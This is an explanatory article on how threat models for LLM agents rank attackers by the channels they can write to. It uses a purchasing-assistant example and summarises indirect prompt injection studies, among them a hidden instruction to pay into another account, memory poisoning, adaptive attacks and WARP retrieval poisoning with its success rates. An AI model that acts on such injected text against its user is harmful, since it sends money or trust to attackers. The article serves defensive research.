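# How Threat Models for LLM Agents Grade Attackers by What They Can Control

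## What an LLM agent reads and who can write it

In computer security, a threat model states what a system has to protect, from whom, and on what assumptions. For ordinary software, it usually describes the attacker's access, such as that of a stranger on the network, a customer with a password, or an employee with administrator rights. Large language models (LLMs) are programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next. A sentence in an email can be enough to change what such a program does, so an attacker may be able to steer it without logging in to anything. Threat models for these systems therefore grade attackers largely by what they can write to, and understanding those grades requires knowing what the system reads.

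An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading text, calling tools and acting on the results. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides such an agent into six components: the model, a planning module, memory, a tool-execution layer, an interface to other agents, and the surrounding software that connects all of these to the world.

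### The agent loop

In each turn of the loop that *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes, the agent plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates the state. The loop stops when the agent has met its goal, used up its budget or refused to continue.

The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, conventional software around the model (the runtime) carries out the call and adds the result to the context window. The context window is all the text the model reads before producing its next output, regardless of who wrote it.

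Some tools belong to the runtime. Others sit on separate servers, and agents can discover and call them through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the 28 July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the agent's software asks a server for its tools, and the server replies with a name and description for each. That list normally goes into the context window, so whoever runs the server has written part of what the model reads before anybody has used a tool. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing. The protocol's overview says implementers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the protocol cannot enforce this.

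Retrieval lets an agent consult more documents than fit in its context window. Software turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the indexed passages whose numbers are closest, and appends those passages to the context. The document collection and its index make up the retrieval store. Agent memory consists of records the agent keeps from one session and reads in later ones. An agent may also work with a peer agent, which is another agent that sends it messages, results or delegated tasks. Text from all three sources is added to the context window.

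### A purchasing assistant and its write channels

Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing assistant. It reads suppliers' email, searches an index of the company's internal documents, keeps memory between sessions, pays through a tool on an MCP server, and negotiates with a supplier's AI agent. An employee asks it to reorder 400 bearings at no more than last quarter's price.

The assistant's context window starts with the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions and the employee's request. The assistant searches the index, and the runtime adds a few passages from a supply contract. It opens the inbox and reads a quotation. It looks up the supplier in its memory and finds a note with a bank account number. It sends the supplier's agent an offer and gets back a higher price with a paragraph of justification. Then it calls the payment tool, reads the confirmation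 and writes itself a new note. When it makes the payment, the window contains the company's own instructions as well as text from the payment firm, whoever drafted the contract, the supplier's sales office, the supplier's agent and an earlier session of the assistant.

A write channel is a route for putting text, data or code into the agent system. These are the purchasing assistant's write channels and the people who can write to each without breaking into anything.

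| Write channel | What comes through it | Who can normally write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and settings | Standing instructions, permissions, the list of connected servers | The company's developers and administrators |
| Employee's request | The task, and anything the employee pastes in | Employees with an account |
| Inbox | Messages and attachments | Anyone who has the address |
| Document index | Contracts, price lists, policies | Staff with upload rights, and suppliers if the company files their documents automatically |
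| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The assistant, and administrators of the database |
| Payment tool's description | Its name, purpose and parameters | The operator of the payment server |
| Payment tool's results | Confirmations, errors, transaction records | The server's operator, and payees if a record carries their free text |
| Payment tool's code | The program that moves the money | The server's operator, and the authors of the software it depends on |
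| Supplier's agent | Offers, arguments, documents | The supplier, and anyone whose text that agent reads |
| Model and runtime | Weights (the model's learned numbers), agent software, updates | The model's developer and the software vendors |

Some of these people can reach more than the right-hand column shows. Only the assistant writes its notes, but those notes depend on what it has read, so a supplier who can only email the inbox can still end up with its own words in the assistant's memory. An emailed attachment can also reach the index if somebody later files it there. Attackers can even reach an agent through channels that don't look like writing, such as logs, because an agent that reads logs reads whatever went into them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run computer clusters, lists a log line from a program the attacker runs as content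 an attacker may control.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Who can write an agent's inputs matters mainly because the model cannot reliably separate instructions from material it is only meant to consult. "Pay this invoice today" is an order when it comes from the employee, but in a supplier's email it is only evidence of what the supplier wants. Chu gives the usual order of authority, from highest to lowest, as developer, operator, user and environment, and argues that most agents in practice trust the environment far more than they should.

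Everything in the model's context window arrives as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process language. Developers divide the sequence with role tags, which label each stretch as the user's text, the model's own reasoning, or a tool's output, and they train models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags determine how a model internally represents roles. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the text was identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When the researchers then put passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning under the user's tag, the style overrode the tag. The classifiers gave an average probability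 of 85% that these passages were the model's own reasoning and 2% that they were the user's.

Measured role confusion also correlates with how often attacks on agents succeed. When Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out private data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where role confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. Another of their tests supports a causal reading. When they reworded forged passages to keep the argument but drop the imitated style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

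Models do not obey everything they read. In one of the same paper's experiments, a plain fake command on a web page worked at most 2% of the time on five of six models and 26% of the time on the sixth. Ye and colleagues suspect that the resistant models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to track who was speaking, which would explain why a change of style undid the resistance. The six models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. The experiments do undermine the assumption that a label on the text settles how much authority a model gives it.

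Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. Parameterised queries solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before the visitor's text goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this solution depends on SQL having a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, which natural language lacks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model only predicts the next token and that there may never be a complete fix. He recommends that designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component whose privileges an outsider can always try to use. *A Lifecycle and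 Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) is more optimistic about the long run and lists research that might yet produce a real separation between instructions and data, such as regions of the context with enforced types. The post and the survey agree that the delimiters, role labels and written warnings used today help but do not amount to a security boundary.

### Indirect prompt injection

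Prompt injection got its name in 2022. At first, people thought of the attacker as the user, typing something into a chatbot to get around its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is someone other than the user. The attacker places text in material the agent reads, and the text makes the agent act for the attacker instead of the user. For example, a supplier might hide an instruction to the purchasing assistant in the white space of a quotation.

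Their paper classified the ways of delivering such text. An attacker can leave it where a search will find it, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it in themselves. A short first injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one. The researchers built a test agent on GPT-4 with search, email, an address book and a small memory, fairly similar to the purchasing assistant. In one demonstration, the agent forwarded a malicious email to the contacts in its address book. In another, it stored part of the injected text in its memory. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation, when the stored text took effect again. Injections also worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat, using text on a web page that the user could not see.

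The demonstrations ran a test agent on prepared content, so they show that the attacks were possible in early 2023 but not how often they would have worked. The paper is still historically important because it shifted attention from what the user types to who else can write text that the agent reads.

### What a threat model has to state

Chu describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence, while Narisetty and colleagues list the assets, a trust label for each input, and what the attacker controls and knows. Together, these cover most of what a reader needs from a threat model. One for the purchasing assistant might read as follows. The assets are the money it can pay out and the confidential prices it can look up. The attacker wants an invoice paid into the wrong account. They control only one email address, and they know that the company uses an assistant but not which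 model it runs on. The designer trusts the payment server and the model's weights, and the analysis excludes anyone who has broken into the bank.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes what its attacker controls unusually clearly, and in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the attacker. The attacker is a seller who wants a buyer's assistant to favour one product. The seller can write only the material about that product that the assistant will read. The seller cannot alter the system prompt or the user's instructions, the user's private information, the public facts about the products, the assistant's tools and permissions, the retrieval mechanism, or the screen on which the user decides.

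A trust boundary is a place where text, data or commands pass between parties or components that the designer trusts to different degrees. The inbox is an obvious example. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies five trust boundaries in agents that research a question on the web. One that is easy to overlook lies inside the agent, at the point where what it has already read determines what it looks for next. In the purchasing assistant, a part number in a supplier's email can determine which contracts the assistant pulls from the index.

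The trusted computing base is the set of components that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Threat models differ on what belongs in it. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights, the system prompt, the software that confines the tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the index of the company's own documents. Narisetty and colleagues label memory, other agents' output, and all retrieved documents untrusted. Slipping a false price list into the purchasing assistant's index therefore breaks an assumption of Dehghantanha's threat model but is an ordinary attack in Narisetty and colleagues'.

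Threat models also disagree about how far to trust the language model. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), on keeping customers' data apart when agents use a common tool server, gives the attacker complete control of which tools the agent calls and with what arguments. It assumes the attacker cannot forge the identity provider's signatures, obtain the database credentials, run code on the server or change its source. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) places the reasoning model inside the trust boundary and rules its compromise out of scope for the threats it lists, even though those threats include documents written to manipulate the agent. This leaves it unclear whether a model redirected by a malicious email counts as trusted or compromised.

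### What a success rate measures

Most evidence about attacks on agents is reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or runs in which the attacker reaches their goal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that this rate is an estimate, and that the threat model defines what is being estimated by specifying what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, and what constraints and information the attacker has. Comparing rates that estimate different things is like comparing the three-year survival rate under one treatment with the two-year rate under another. They find that such comparisons are common in published work on jailbreaks (prompts by which users get a model to comply with harmful requests), and their reasoning applies equally to agents. Even when two rates refer to the same quantity, they can mislead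 if the judge that scores the attempts, often another model, scores them badly.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 under indirect injection in coding tasks, where the attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A report could give any of the three as the success rate, and readers couldn't calculate the other two from the first. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so presumably some targets were much harder than others, or the later attempts were too similar to the earlier ones. For the purchasing assistant, the relevant figure depends on whether a supplier can send one email or a hundred before somebody notices.

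An attacker's success rate can depend on the software around the model, even when what the attacker can write stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested their attacker, a seller, against the same assistant model, GPT-5, in three environments, with the same tasks and six language models playing the buyer. Compared with neutral product text, the seller's text raised the share of episodes in which the buyer approved the product by 77.4 percentage points in one environment, 47.0 in another and 33.7 in the third.

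A threat model needs to state attacker knowledge (what the attacker knows about the model, the user's task and the defences) separately, because two attackers who can write to the same inbox may differ greatly in what they know. For example, a former employee may have read the purchasing assistant's instructions, which an outsider would have to guess. Luo and colleagues, who rank attackers in levels by capability, ask that evaluations report knowledge alongside the level, since success rates from different papers are otherwise not comparable.

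## How attackers are ranked by what they control

A natural way to rank attackers is by the set of channels they can write to, which is called their capability level. Attacker B dominates attacker A, meaning B is at least as strong, when B's set contains every channel in A's. B can then carry out any attack open to A by copying it exactly and leaving the extra channels alone. A defence that stops everything B can do therefore also stops everything A can do, so it doesn't need to be tested against A separately.

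This is a claim about which attacks are possible, and it assumes that B knows at least as much as A and has at least as many attempts. It does not predict that a test will find a higher success rate for B, because researchers often write a new attack for each kind of attacker they study, and the one they write for the stronger attacker may be worse.

### Comparable and incomparable attackers

Some pairs of attackers are easy to rank. A payee may be able to put a few words into the payment tool's transaction records, while the operator of the payment server fully controls those records and the tool's description and code. The operator therefore dominates the payee.

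If the company's mail filter only lets through messages from registered suppliers, a supplier's salesperson can write to the inbox and nowhere else. The operator can write to three channels, but not to the inbox. Neither set of channels contains the other, so the two attackers are incomparable, which is different from being equally strong. The operator can use the tool's code to send the money elsewhere and return a normal confirmation, without having to persuade the model of anything. The salesperson can't do that, but can put false terms in a quotation, which the assistant reads when it is looking for a price and expects to find one in an email. The operator could try to mention bearing prices in the tool's description, but if the company checks descriptions against an approved copy, that attempt fails while the salesperson's email still gets through.

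The example depends on the mail filter. If the inbox accepts mail from anyone, the operator can also send a fake quotation and so dominates the salesperson. Every attacker's set includes the channels that are open to the public. The ranking of two attackers therefore depends partly on the deployment, and the same two people may be comparable at one company but not at another.

A single ladder of levels works only if every pair of levels is comparable. The ten write channels in the earlier table of the purchasing assistant give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of channels an attacker could control. A ladder on which each level contains the one below it can have at most eleven levels, including the attacker who can write nothing. Among the 523,776 pairs of different sets, one set contains the other in 58,025, or about 11%. Real attackers' sets aren't random, since whoever controls a tool's code usually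 controls its results as well, so they are probably comparable more often than this. But a ladder still has to leave out most of the combinations or rank sets that aren't comparable.

### The levels C0 to C6

The most detailed published ranking of attackers is by Luo and colleagues. It ranks those who target deep research agents, which search the web over many rounds and write a report with citations. Luo and colleagues also classified 34 empirical studies by the attacker each one assumes.

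| Level | What the attacker can do | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing. There is no adversary, only failures such as invented references | 1 |
| C1 | Publish their own web pages | 23 |
| C2 | Edit existing pages on other people's sites, such as forum comments or encyclopedia entries | 3 |
| C3 | Insert entries into search results, through advertisements, a compromised search proxy or a malicious search tool | 2 |
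| C4 | Submit requests to the agent as a user | 5 |
| C5 | Observe the agent's queries or network traffic | 2 |
| C6 | Control search services, crawlers, tool servers or sub-agents | 0 |

The counts add up to 36 because two of the 34 studies cover both C1 and C4. About two thirds of the studies assume an attacker who publishes pages (C1), partly because of which studies were selected. Twelve are about generative engines, which are search or recommendation systems that use a language model to write or rank the answers, and ten of those twelve assume C1. The typical attacker in the generative engine studies is a seller who rewrites a product page to be recommended more often. Without these studies, C1 still appears in 13 of the remaining 22, or 59%, so the two-thirds figure somewhat overstates how common C1 is in research on agents.

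Luo and colleagues say that their levels run from weakest to strongest. Does the order hold up under the containment rule?

Up to C3, each level roughly contains the ones below it. Anyone can publish a web page, so every attacker has C1, and it belongs near the bottom. C2 adds pages that the attacker doesn't own. C3 adds places in the search results, and an attacker who can put any page there has less need to edit one that already ranks well. The containment isn't perfect, because a C2 attacker benefits from the reputation of somebody else's site, and an advertiser at C3 may have no way to do that.

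C4 doesn't fit this order because it doesn't include all of C3's capabilities. A malicious user can type requests to the agent but can't control its search results. The two attackers also have different goals. In four of the five C4 studies, the user is the attacker and tries to get the agent to produce harmful content, whereas in the C3 studies the user is the victim.

C5 is even harder to justify as a higher level, because an observer writes nothing. Judged by write channels alone, the observer has only what the public has and belongs beside C1, yet Luo and colleagues place C5 above the attacker who controls search results. But an observer can still learn private information. Luo and colleagues describe MosaicLeaks, a benchmark of 1,001 research tasks that combine private company documents with the public web. From the query log alone, an adversary model could infer what the user was researching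 and the answers to private questions. The other C5 study found that the sequence of domains an agent visits, together with data about the network packets, reveals characteristics of the user even when the queries are hidden. An attacker at C3 may have no access to any of this information.

One way to repair the ranking is to count the channels an attacker can read as well as those they can write to, while keeping the containment rule. The observer then ranks above an attacker who has only the public channels, but cannot be ranked against C2, C3 or C4. The ranking can then also include an attacker who observes the queries and publishes pages to match them. None of the 34 studies combines C5 with another level.

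C6 covers several kinds of attacker. Someone who runs the search service can insert results and see the queries, and so dominates both C3 and C5, but someone who controls one sub-agent might have neither power. The boundary between C6 and C3 is also unclear, because a malicious search tool counts as C3 while control of a search service or tool server counts as C6.

The levels are therefore better understood as labels for types of capability than as a ranking of strength. Luo and colleagues come close to this view themselves. From an attack that edits pages agents already retrieve often, they conclude that the type of capability matters more than its strength.

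### Lists, classes and axes

Other schemes avoid a ladder. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lists five adversary capabilities and allows them to combine:

- A1: the adversary controls some content the agent will read, such as a log line or a ticket.
- A2: the adversary runs or has compromised a tool server, and can change its descriptions and responses at any time.
- A3: the agent writes and runs code under the adversary's influence, as a consequence of A1 or A2.
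- A4: a user with few privileges tries to exceed them through the agent.
- A5: there is no adversary, and the model's own errors do the harm.

A list whose items can combine is already close to the set definition, but the items are not all the same kind. A5 corresponds to C0 and describes no attacker, while A3 is something an attacker achieves after starting from A1 or A2. That leaves three ways for an attacker to get in, through content, tool servers or user requests.

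Chu instead classifies each attack on four axes: position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Position comes closest to write channels and has three values. An external attacker has no access to the system but can plant content where the agent may find it. A semi-trusted principal has legitimate but limited access, like an ordinary user. A supply-chain attacker can compromise the models, tools or frameworks used to build the agent. Separating the axes avoids much of the confusion of a single scale, and Chu doesn't try to rank the goals. But the three positions still form a short ranking, with the same weakness as the longer one. For example, a supply-chain attacker who has planted code in a software package doesn't necessarily have an account with the company that uses it.

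Chu also divides the people and systems around an agent into six actor classes (developer, operator, user, peer agent, supply-chain actor and environment). He says they cannot be completely ordered, because a malicious operator and a malicious supply-chain actor call for different controls. His table gives each class a degree of trust, which describes how far a designer means to obey that actor, not how much the actor can alter. The supply-chain actor, for example, gets no trust but may be able to put a backdoor in the model.

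Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun list five adversary classes without ranking them. The table below shows where the same attacker would fall in each scheme, with Chu's position axis in the fourth column and Dehghantanha and Homayoun's classes in the fifth.

| What the attacker controls | C0 to C6 | A1 to A5 | Position | Adversary class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web page or document the agent may read | C1 or C2 | A1 | External | Malicious content provider |
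| Requests to the agent | C4 | A4 | Semi-trusted principal | External attacker |
| A tool server | C6, or C3 for a search tool | A2 | Supply-chain | Supply-chain attacker, compromised service or content provider |
| Another agent | C6, for a sub-agent | No separate entry | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| The system prompt or settings | No entry | No entry | No separate entry | Insider or developer |
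| Nothing, but sees the traffic | C5 | No entry | No entry | No entry |

The schemes disagree most visibly about how to rank an ordinary user. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat this user as an outsider with no special access, Chu as someone with partial trust, and Luo and colleagues as a stronger attacker than one who controls search results. The rankings differ partly because the schemes are meant for different systems. Anyone can type into a public chatbot, but only staff can instruct a company's internal agent.

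Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scheme spreads tool servers across even more classes. A third-party service that returns manipulative responses is a content provider, a plugin with hidden code is a supply-chain attack, and a compromised legitimate service has its own class. The classes differ in how the attacker gained control, but the agent may receive identical text in all three cases. Only the channel matters for a defence that acts on the text, though how the attacker gained control of it matters to the people who decide which services to buy or how quickly to revoke a key.

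*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* also starts with separate adversaries, and for some of them it states what they don't control as well as what they do. Someone who controls a tool's behaviour, for example, does not control the component that decides whether an action is allowed. The paper then pools the adversaries' powers. They may inject content, manipulate tool outputs and try to forge credentials, but they can't forge the signature of anyone whose key they don't hold. Pooling makes ranking unnecessary, because an attacker with all of these powers can do anything the separate adversaries can. However, a defence then has to withstand combinations of powers that may be rare in practice, and a designer with a limited budget can't tell from the pooled model which adversary to deal with first.

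### Capability vectors and weighted sums

A set records only whether an attacker can write to a channel, but control comes in degrees. An attacker may control one forum comment or a thousand web pages. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, represent these degrees with a capability vector, a list of scores between 0 and 1. OpenClaw is a self-hosted system in which one or more agents propose actions that the software can execute directly on the computer.

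The vector is (N, P, S, L). N is how much of the network the attacker can reach the system from, P is the ability to shape messages that agents read, S is influence over skills and extensions, and L is access to the computer itself. The paper's threat model later adds a fifth component for the ability to obtain credentials. One attacker dominates another when every one of their scores is at least as high:

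A ≼ B if and only if aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every component i.

When all the scores are 0 or 1, this is the containment rule for sets. Jamshidi and colleagues draw the same conclusion from it, that a vulnerability open to one attacker is also open to any attacker who dominates them. It also lets them run controlled experiments by raising one score while holding the others fixed.

Dominance leaves many pairs unranked, and unranked attackers are awkward to put on the axis of a graph. So the researchers also combine the scores into one number. In the version with four components, it is

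‖A‖ = ω_N N + ω_P P + ω_S S + ω_L L,

where the weights ω express how much each kind of access matters. They fixed the weights before the experiments to reflect the priorities of a realistic company. Every attacker now has a place on one scale. But where neither attacker dominates, their order comes from the weights.

If the two channels are an inbox and a tool, an attacker with full control of the inbox and none of the tool is written (1, 0). An attacker with partial control of both might be written (0.3, 0.6).

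| Weights (inbox, tool) | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (0.3, 0.6) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | (1, 0) |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.51 | (0.3, 0.6) |

The attackers are the same in every row. If the weights add up to 1, the attacker with the inbox ranks higher if the inbox's weight is above roughly 0.46 and lower if it is below. With positive weights, the sum never contradicts dominance. Where dominance doesn't settle the ranking, the sum's ranking depends on a judgement about what the company has to lose, though it looks like a measurement. Fixing the weights in advance keeps researchers from choosing them to suit their results, but another company could reasonably choose different weights.

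A sum also misses powers that are dangerous in combination. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* draws on an observation popularised by the programmer Simon Willison that serious harm typically requires an agent session to combine untrusted input, sensitive access, and a way to communicate externally or change something. An attacker may gain little from any one of these alone. A weighted sum counts each one separately, so it can't reflect that the last missing one adds more danger than the others.

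The experiments on OpenClaw give the single score only mixed support. Higher scores went with higher rates of trust boundary failure, weighted by each boundary's importance, and the score accounted for 42% of the variation in that measure. The score was much less closely related to privilege drift, which is the change in the credentials and actions available during a run. The correlation was 0.235 across nine observations, which is too weak, on so few points, to distinguish from chance. Jamshidi and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a positive curvature in their data that privilege grows at an increasing rate as attackers become more capable, a conclusion that needs more evidence. The correlation may be weak because attackers with similar totals can control quite different channels, but nine observations are too few to establish that either.

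### Knowledge, budget and persistence

Two attackers with the same write channels can have very different chances of success. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a defence of the same name against indirect prompt injection. When the agent proposes a tool call, the defence reruns that step with the outside text rewritten to weaken any commands in it. If the agent no longer makes a similar call, the defence flags the original as suspect.

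The researchers consider two attackers, both of whom can put any text into tool results at any step. Neither can change the user's input, the system prompt or the model's weights. The "realistic" attacker doesn't know how the agent works, what defence protects it or what the user has asked for, and never sees what the agent does, so at best they can write text that tends to work on many systems. The "adaptive" attacker knows all of this and sees the agent's inputs and outputs, including the defence's reactions, so they can revise the text until it works.

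AttriGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to 0%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini-2.5 as the agent's model. For other defences that had done well against fixed attacks, the adaptive rate ranged from 29.5% to 82.0%. A table that graded attackers only by what they can write would put all of these results in one row, and readers would not see that several defences that look almost equally good against fixed attacks perform very differently against adaptive ones.

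However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the adaptive attacker knows the defence and the task, gets feedback and has many tries. The figures don't separate these advantages, and a defender would want to know which of them matters because some are harder to obtain than others. A criminal who can't see inside a company's purchasing assistant might still buy the same product, put the same defence in front of it and practise for a month. That would supply much of the knowledge and feedback, but not the details of a particular employee's request.

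Chu grades attackers' knowledge on a separate scale. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a grey-box attacker also knows the architecture, and a white-box attacker has full access. Each level includes the one before, but the scale lacks a level for attackers who know less than the black-box attacker. The realistic attacker of He and colleagues, for example, sees no outputs at all, which is normal for someone who hides an instruction in an email and waits. Research on poisoned document collections can also overstate what attackers know. According to Luo and colleagues, experiments usually assume that the attacker knows the question in advance. An attacker on a deep research agent knows the topic at most, because the agent rewrites its queries as it goes.

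Knowledge and control also overlap in some cases. Luo and colleagues treat a view of the agent's traffic as a separate capability level, C5, while He and colleagues treat a view of the agent's inputs and outputs as part of what the adaptive attacker knows. Either choice is defensible, but a reader comparing the two papers needs to notice that they put a similar power under different headings.

Budget is how much money, or how many messages or attempts, an attacker can use on a channel they already control. The total is not always the best measure. Luo and colleagues discuss an attack called Breadcrumbing, whose designers observed that a single planted page tends to get lost among the others because search agents follow up and cross-check. The attack became significantly more successful when the attacker could add one controlled entry to the results of every query. Luo and colleagues conclude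 that evaluations of agents that search repeatedly should measure the number of entries per round. If two attackers at C3 each planted twenty entries, one all at the first query and the other spread over twenty queries, the second would probably do better.

Persistence can describe the attacker or the attack. Chu's persistence axis separates attackers who keep up a campaign over many sessions from those who interact once. Chu separately classifies attacks by the gap between planting a payload and its taking effect, which may be immediate, within one session, across sessions, or not tied to sessions at all. He maps the persistence axis onto this classification, but either kind of persistence can occur without the other. A supplier who sends a single email is a one-shot attacker, even if the assistant saves the email's contents and acts on them months later. Someone else may send a new injection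 every day for a year, each of which either works at once or fails. A mail filter that blocks repeat senders would help against the daily sender but not against the saved email.

The attacker's goal also matters, since some goals need more from the agent than others. He and colleagues distinguish attacks that require a tool the user's task doesn't need from attacks that only change the arguments of a tool the task already uses. If a user asks the purchasing assistant to summarise quotations, the task doesn't need the payment tool, so the company can block a payment by switching that tool off for the task. If the task is to pay a supplier, the tool has to stay on, and the attacker only needs to change the account number. Restricting the tools therefore stops only the first attack, even though the email and the inbox may be the same in both cases.

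### Indirect reach

So far the attacker's set has contained only the channels they can write to directly. They can also write indirectly to any channel the agent writes to on their behalf, because what an agent writes may reflect what it has read, as with the purchasing assistant's notes. The level at entry is the set of channels the attacker can write to at the start, and the level reached is that set plus any channels they gain through the agent.

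An analyst finds the level reached by starting with the attacker's entry set. For each channel in the set, the analyst adds any other channel into which the agent could carry text or instructions that arrive there. The analyst then does the same for each added channel until no new ones turn up.

Suppose a salesperson can only write to the purchasing assistant's inbox. The assistant reads the salesperson's email and saves a note about the supplier in its memory. It then pays an invoice and copies a reference from the email into the payment. If the payment tool later returns that reference in a transaction record, the salesperson's words appear in a tool result. The assistant may also repeat a claim from the email when it negotiates with another supplier's agent. The salesperson started with only the inbox but can now have some influence over the assistant's memory, the payment tool's results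 and the messages to another company's agent. They still can't change the payment tool's description or code, so they remain incomparable with the operator of the payment server.

Similarly, Luo and colleagues point out that a deep research report published on the open web becomes material for later searches. A C1 attacker, who can publish only their own pages, may then see their claim repeated on a site they don't own. This gives them part of what distinguishes C2, though they still can't edit the site.

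Several of the published schemes mix how attackers get in with how far they get. The malicious generated code at A3 is a level an attacker reaches, but it is listed alongside two ways in. The credentials in Jamshidi and colleagues' extended vector can be either, because an attacker may have stolen a password beforehand or may obtain one only after the agent has started to obey them. A score for credentials doesn't show which. Dehghantanha and Homayoun handle this better by dividing attackers' goals into enablers, which widen what the attacker can do next (such as gaining privileges or a lasting foothold), and outcomes, which are the harm itself (such as data theft or fraud). They also draw attacks as graphs in which each step has its own precondition, so readers can see which access the attacker needed at the start and which they acquired on the way.

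An attacker who acts through an agent has less control than one who acts directly. The assistant may paraphrase the salesperson's email, save only the price, or refuse to save anything. The level reached is therefore an upper limit, and the chance of reaching it depends on every step. If saving the note works half the time, the note later has the desired effect half the time, and the two are independent, the attack works a quarter of the time. For attacks in several stages, Jamshidi and colleagues instead use one minus the product of the stages' failure rates, which gives three quarters for the same two stages. That is the chance that at least one stage succeeds, so it suits an attacker with two alternative routes but not one who must complete both steps in order.

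A designer can also skip these probabilities and assume the worst. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* assumes that once an injection succeeds, the adversary fully controls which tools the agent calls next and with what arguments. Under that assumption, an attacker who wrote a single log line can make the agent do the same things as one who runs a tool server. The server's operator is still stronger, because they also control the server and receive any data the agent sends there.

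## Attackers who write content the agent reads

A content author is an attacker who can only write material the agent may read, such as a web page, a forum comment, a product review or an email. They cannot change the system prompt, the user's request, the tool definitions, the model's weights or the runtime, and they cannot force the agent to open what they wrote. Becoming a content author takes almost no money or effort, so a designer can rarely rule one out.

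Someone is a content author because of the text they control, however that text reaches the model. A payee who fills in the reference field of a bank transfer is therefore a content author, even though the purchasing assistant reads the reference in a result from the payment tool. But someone who can add poisoned passages directly to the company's private index has access that a content author lacks.

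### From planted text to a completed attack

The attack works only if the agent fetches the material, the attacker's words reach the context window, the model acts on them, and nobody notices in time to undo the result. If each condition is met half the time once the earlier ones have been met, the attack works one time in sixteen.

The purchasing assistant opens nearly every email it receives, so a supplier can almost always get it to read malicious text by sending an email. The owner of a web page depends on a search returning the page, and usually doesn't know what the agent will search for.

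Text that the agent fetches may not reach the model. The software that passes it on may strip out a page's markup, keep only the first few thousand words, or pick the passages that best match the query. Keeping only the visible text removes an instruction in a page's hidden metadata, and cutting a long thread short removes a comment at the bottom.

An attacker can use the text to give the model instructions or false information. For example, a supplier's quotation might include an instruction to pay into a different account, or a false claim that a rival's bearings failed a safety test. The false claim contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions will let it through.

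Users often see only the agent's final answer, so they may not notice an attack. The agent might report the odd instruction, follow it without saying so, or repeat a false claim with a citation that makes it look checked.

### New pages and edited pages

Luo and colleagues rank someone who publishes a new web page as C1 and someone who comments on an established page as C2. A comment benefits from the established page's existing place in search results, which a new page still has to gain. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied the second kind of attacker in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, using an attack they call WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning).

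WARP works because the same few pages come up for many related questions. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a page's recurrence. For a page u and a set Q of related questions, it is

ρ(u; Q) = (number of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) / (number of questions in Q).

One study gave three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as choosing antivirus software or cancelling a broadband contract. Platforms where users write the content, such as Reddit and YouTube, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. Each system retrieved the same page from one of these platforms for two or more questions on at least 10 of the 11 topics. OmniThink retrieved one product comparison video for 11 different questions.

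The attacker picks a page with high recurrence and adds a short recommendation to it. The researchers simulated this without posting anything online. Whenever a search returned the target page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the snippet, the short extract a search engine shows with each result. These are the results with one edited page per topic.

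| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a search returned the edited page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that cited the edited page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Reports that named the attacker's product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Reports that named it, counting only runs that returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

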